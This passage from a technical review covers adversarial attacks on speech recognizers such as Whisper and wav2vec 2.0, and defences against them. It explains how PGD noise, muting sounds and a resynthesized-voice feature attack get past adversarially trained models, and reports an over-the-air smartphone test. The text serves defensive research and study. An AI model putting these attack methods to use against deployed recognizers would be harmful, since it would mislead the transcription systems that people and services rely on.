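| Informed, but skipping a step in the gradient | Noise, filter and vote | DeepSpeech 2 | Attack needed 7 to 13 times the amplitude |
| | Neural codecs | Whisper base, wav2vec 2.0 | Low WER, probably misleading |
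| Not stated | Noise alone | Whisper base | WER of 21.4% at 40 dB |
| **Unaware only** | Diffusion, as filter and detector | DeepSpeech | No chosen sentences, many false alarms |
| **Unaware only** | Low-pass filter, WaveGuard, AudioPure, vote over formats | Whisper small | WER of 57% to 79% under the feature attack |

Only the codec experiment clearly tests Whisper against an informed attacker. Even that experiment may understate the danger, because Prescott and colleagues lowered $\tau$ on the same schedule for every codec and did not look for the most damaging one.

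## Defences that retrain the model

A filter or codec leaves the recognizer's weights unchanged, so an attacker who gets past it can exploit the same weaknesses. Retraining is meant to remove those weaknesses. In a June 2026 experiment, adversarially trained versions of Whisper small had a WER of 8% to 10% under PGD, compared with 61% for the original. But when the attack resynthesized the speaker's voice instead of adding noise, the retrained models' WER was about 70%, even though people could transcribe the recordings almost perfectly.

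### Training on the worst noise

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the recordings as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the most damaging version of each recording:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a recording, $y$ for its correct transcript and $\epsilon$ for the limit on the noise $\delta$. The maximum inside the brackets is an untargeted attack. For each batch of recordings, the developer runs PGD against the current model, adds the resulting noise to the recordings, and updates the weights so that the model transcribes them correctly. The next batch needs new noise, because noise that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones.

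PGD only approximately maximises the loss. If the search is weak, the model trains on noise that does little harm. Training can even lower the loss by making the model's gradients misleading, which hinders the search without making the model more robust.

The search also takes a lot of computation. With ten PGD steps, each update needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network, ten to compute the noise and one to change the weights. In Whisper, each pass covers 1,500 encoder positions, even when the speech fills only part of the 30-second window. The decoder then scores its whole vocabulary, about 50,000 entries, at every token. For a 30-token transcript, that makes about 1.5 million scores per pass, compared with ten for a model that sorts recordings into ten classes.

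Training must also cover more kinds of error when outputs are long, including stopping early, repeating endlessly and switching language. The usual loss scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, so noise that maximizes this loss may not cause any of these errors. Protecting against muting may therefore require training on muting sounds as well, which takes more computation.

Kürzinger and colleagues limited computation by generating each adversarial example with a single gradient step. Training on these examples lowered their hybrid CTC/attention model's WER from 90% to 55% under attack and from 18.3% to 16.5% on clean audio. A transcript with a 55% WER is still of little use, and an attack with more gradient steps might have raised the WER further.

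The improvement on clean speech suggests that adversarial noise can serve as data augmentation. Sun, Guo and colleagues used it this way in *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition* (2019). They argued that a disturbance in the sound can easily spread to the language side of an end-to-end model, because the model combines acoustic and linguistic information. They reduced the error rate by a relative 7.0% to 12.2% on the test sets of AISHELL-2, a large Mandarin speech collection. They measured accuracy under ordinary recording conditions, so the result is not evidence that the model resists attacks.

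### Extra tasks and the choice of decoder

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, tried a cheaper approach. They trained one encoder on several tasks at once, expecting this to produce features that are harder to manipulate. Their model had a Conformer encoder with a CTC layer, an attention decoder and a small network that classified the speaker's accent as American or Indian. The training loss was

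$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_A\big[\lambda_C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} + (1-\lambda_C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}\big] + (1-\lambda_A)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{accent}}$$

where $\lambda_C$ divides the weight between the two ways of transcribing, and $\lambda_A$ divides it between transcription and accent. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 260,000 English recordings from Common Voice, without any adversarial examples.

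They attacked about 1,000 test recordings with targeted PGD, using meaningless placeholder text of similar length as the target. The noise could have an $L_2$ norm of up to 2.0. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, a five-second recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 has a norm of about 14, so this limit corresponds to an SNR of about 17 dB. The table gives the WER against the attacker's sentence, so a higher figure means a safer model:

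| Trained on | Used to transcribe | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 38% | 15% | 7% |
| Attention | Attention | 93% | 72% | 50% |
| CTC and attention | Both | 62% | 37% | 20% |
| CTC and attention | Attention | 100% | 81% | 63% |
| Attention and accent | Attention | 98% | 78% | 58% |
| All three | Attention | 101% | 85% | 67% |

Training with both CTC and attention helped only if the operator transcribed without the CTC layer. When the operator used both decoders together, as is usual in hybrid CTC/attention systems, the attacker came much closer to the target than against a model trained on attention alone. The same weights gave 20% or 63%, depending on the decoder.

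Das and Chau suggest that CTC's "peaky" behaviour is responsible. A CTC model tends to output blanks with brief spikes of near certainty for the real symbols. An attacker who creates such spikes for the wrong symbols gives the target a very high CTC score, which can outweigh the attention decoder's score when the system combines them. This agrees with the Carlini-Wagner results of Olivier and Raj, where less noise was needed to fool the CTC models than their attention counterparts.

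The extra training did not appear to reduce accuracy on clean speech. The WER was 16.6% for the model trained on attention alone, 20.9% for CTC alone and 15.9% for one of the versions trained on attention and accent.

The gain under attack looks smaller when measured in attack steps. The best model's WER against the target was 67% after 2,000 steps. The model trained on attention alone fell to that level between 1,000 steps (72%) and 1,500 (58%), so the defence at most doubled the steps the attacker needed for the same result. The WER was still falling when the experiment ended.

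The accent task contributed little of this. Das and Chau added it to the combined CTC and attention training at three values of $\lambda_C$. With attention decoding, the WER against the target after 2,000 steps rose by about four points at one value and five at another, and fell by about four at the third. With the attention decoder alone, this WER ranged from 47% to 58% as they varied the weight on accent, compared with 50% without the accent task. These differences could be chance variation between training runs.

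When the operator dropped the CTC layer, the attack also stopped using the CTC loss. An adaptive attacker who has the weights could still use that loss to guide the attack. An encoder output that makes the CTC layer produce the target may well lead the attention decoder to the same words, and the CTC results show that PGD finds such outputs easily. Das and Chau did not test this attack.

### Keeping the internal representations steady

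Other defences compare what happens inside the network on clean and attacked speech. Wang, Wu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Whisper this way in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Speech Foundation Model with Vulnerable Attention Consistency Regularization*. They wanted to preserve most of Whisper's accuracy, since that is why people choose it. They measured the similarity of the layers' representations to find the vulnerable layers, then added penalties for changes in attention and features under attack.

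Attention is a sensible place to intervene because it determines which parts of the recording each position draws on. If noise redirects it in an early layer, every later layer works with the wrong information. However, the experiments use LibriSpeech, which is in English, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned model would keep Whisper's accuracy in other languages.

Fine-tuning of this kind must be repeated for every new task. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) made the encoder robust once, before anyone had chosen a task. They worked with large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. For each task, developers freeze the encoder and train only a weighted mixture of its layers and a linear classifier.

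Nobody knows beforehand which layers a future task will use, so the team trained all of them to stay put:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_\delta \Big\{\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e^{\beta d_\ell}\Big)\Big\} + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell\Big]$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the squared distance between layer $\ell$'s outputs with and without the noise, scaled so that layers are comparable and averaged over frames. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, and with $\beta = 30$ it puts most of the weight on the layers whose outputs change most. The last term, with $\lambda = 0.2$, penalizes $c_\ell$, the squared distance between the new and original models' outputs on clean speech. Training used 100 hours of unlabelled Common Voice speech and ten-step PGD with noise at 30 dB.

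A classifier keeps its answer if the noise moves the representation by less than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. With $z(x)$ for the mixture of layers and $m(x)$ for that distance, a sufficient condition is

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 < m(x)$$

The encoder training reduces the left side. A second stage increases the right side by retraining only the classifier on clean recordings so that its boundaries are further from the examples.

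Mousavi and colleagues ran four white-box attacks at 30 dB, each with 50 steps and two restarts. Two of them targeted the defence directly, one by shrinking the margin and one by moving the representation. The team counted a recording as correct only if it survived all four. The next table gives the accuracy with wav2vec 2.0, where "full adversarial training" means retraining the whole network for each task:

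| Task | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Stabilized: clean | Stabilized: attacked | Full adversarial training: clean | Full adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 95.2% | 5.5% | 92.3% | 67.4% | 91.0% | 82.9% |
| Spoken command's intent | 94.1% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 66.7% | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Speaker's identity | 87.6% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 37.7% | 82.1% | 53.0% |
| Emotion | 67.5% | 0.8% | 64.0% | 29.6% | 62.6% | 38.7% |

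Full adversarial training gives more protection but takes 10.7 GPU-hours per task. Stabilizing the encoder takes 18.9 hours once and then 0.37 hours per task, so it uses less GPU time in total for two or more tasks.

Training only the last layer to resist noise raised accuracy under attack by about 23 points on average over the four tasks, compared with 44 for training all the layers (before the classifier was retrained). The penalty on clean speech was just as important, because an encoder can become stable by responding less to everything, including the words. Without the penalty, the noise moved the representation even less, but clean accuracy dropped by 21 points and accuracy under attack rose by only 14.

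These tests use an informed attacker, unlike most in the previous section, but none of the tasks is transcription. This matters because the classifiers average the representation over the whole recording, while a recognizer processes it frame by frame. The training limits the mean squared movement across frames. If all the movement fell on one of 500 frames (ten seconds of speech), that frame could move $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22, times as far as the root mean square. A disturbance that barely affects a recording's average could therefore change a word.

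### Adversarially trained Whisper

Liao and colleagues did test transcription. They compared four versions of Whisper small, each with a different form of adversarial training, on 999 LibriSpeech recordings. One version used the ordinary transcription loss, and the others changed the training in ways such as giving some examples more weight. The table shows the range of WER over the four:

| Attack | Original model | Adversarially trained models |
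|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2% to 17.0% |
| PGD with momentum and nearby gradients | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.5% | 8.7% to 9.4% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% |

The protection against PGD worsened results on clean speech by only about one point. The noise could be fairly loud, because each sample could change by up to 0.02. In a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, noise near that limit throughout would give an SNR of only about 8 dB. Liao and colleagues do not state the limit used in training.

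Every attack was computed on the original Whisper small, and the same files were then played to the retrained models. The PGD figures therefore measure how well noise transfers from the original model to its retrained versions. An attacker with the retrained weights could compute new noise, and the table does not show how much damage that would do.

Stronger variants of PGD suggest that transferred noise could do considerable damage to retrained models. One variant, which uses gradients from nearby points to make noise transfer better, raised the retrained models' WER to between 30% and 39% without access to their weights. Nafez and colleagues, who trained on noise from a fixed public model, also found that an attacker who copied the defence did far more damage than one who used the public model.

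The near-total protection against muting is ambiguous for the same reason. Muting sounds don't carry over to other sizes of Whisper, so any substantial fine-tuning might be enough to stop them. A comparison with a Whisper model fine-tuned on the same clean speech alone would show whether the adversarial examples mattered, but Liao and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also did not compute a new muting sound for a retrained model.

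### Changing the voice instead of adding noise

The feature attack alters a recording's WavLM features and resynthesizes the voice with a vocoder. The search ran for 50 steps, as many as PGD's, and raised Whisper's loss on the correct words. It also penalized abrupt feature changes between frames and energy above 6 kHz to keep the voice sounding natural. Liao and colleagues computed this attack, too, without the retrained models, yet those models made nearly as many errors on it as the original model did.

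Adversarial training covers only waveforms within $\epsilon$ of the original, and the resynthesized voice is nowhere near it. A vocoder can reproduce how a sentence sounds without reproducing where each sound wave rises and falls. Suppose the new waveform $x'$ is as loud as the original $x$ but otherwise uncorrelated with it, sample by sample. Then

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 = \|x'\|_2^2 + \|x\|_2^2 - 2\langle x', x\rangle \approx 2\|x\|_2^2$$

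The change has twice the power of the speech when measured as added noise (an SNR of −3 dB), even if a listener hears no difference.

The developer can't fix this by raising $\epsilon$, because distance between waveforms is a poor measure of whether two recordings contain the same words. A limit large enough to include $x'$ would also include silence, which is only $\|x\|_2$ away from the original. No recognizer could write the correct transcript for every sound in that set.

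The vocoder alone does not explain the errors. When Liao and colleagues resynthesized the recordings without trying to cause mistakes, the WER rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%. They do not report this control for the retrained models, which might transcribe a synthetic voice slightly differently.

The results on AISHELL-1, a Mandarin collection, were similar. The character error rate under the feature attack was 72.3% for the original model and between 65.5% and 66.6% after adversarial training. Here the team computed the attack on a version of Whisper small fine-tuned on one part of the collection, and trained the defended models on another part.

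The attack also transferred to other recognizers, though less strongly. Under attack, the WER was 53.0% for an undefended Whisper large, 42.1% for a CTC model based on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% for one based on HuBERT. Liao and colleagues argue that changes to speech features may transfer well because different recognizers rely on similar features.

### Did listeners still hear the original words?

A high WER counts as an adversarial error only if people still hear the original words. A vocoder can easily change a consonant, and if the attack had turned one sentence into another, Whisper would have been right to transcribe the new one.

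Liao and colleagues asked ten volunteers to transcribe the altered recordings. The volunteers' WER was 5.5%, close to the 5.8% that an earlier study reported for people on clean LibriSpeech. Even if Whisper also missed every word that the volunteers missed, those words would account for only about 8% of the retrained models' errors. The other errors would be on words that people understood, so nearly all of the damage seems to be adversarial.

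The volunteers also compared originals with altered versions and could not tell them apart in 86% of pairs. When they heard only the altered recordings, they reported no noticeable distortion in 92%. On NISQA, an automatic measure of speech quality, the clean recordings scored 3.7, those altered by the feature attack 3.5 and those altered by PGD 3.1.

The listening test is small, and the paper does not say which recordings the volunteers transcribed. If these came from the paired comparison, the volunteers had already heard the clean versions and could have remembered the words. The paper also gives no error rate for the same volunteers on clean recordings.

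In a preliminary physical test, the team played altered versions of 100 sentences spoken by three people through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech recorded the same way. The search had not simulated a room or a loudspeaker, but it may still have worked because the penalty on high frequencies kept the changes in the range that phones and loudspeakers reproduce well. The team used one indoor setting with a fixed volume and did not name the recognizer.

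### Training on resynthesized speech

A developer could put the feature attack inside the training loop and search over changes to the features instead of the waveform:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.1\|E(x)\|}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(V(E(x)+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

with $E$ for WavLM and $V$ for the vocoder. Liao and colleagues suggest developing defences that take features into account, but they did not train one. At their speed of ten seconds per recording, attacking 30,000 recordings once would take 83 GPU-hours, and training usually needs several passes. Fewer steps would cost less but might produce weaker examples.

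A model trained on this attack might resist changes made with WavLM and this vocoder but fail when the attacker uses another pair. *WaveGuard* and the other filters are no substitute for retraining, because the feature attack got past them too. *Self-Supervised Fine-Tuning of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems against Signal Processing Attacks* (2024) combines fine-tuning with a separate network that detects attacks. A detector for resynthesized speech would also have to distinguish attacks from harmless recordings that contain synthetic voices.
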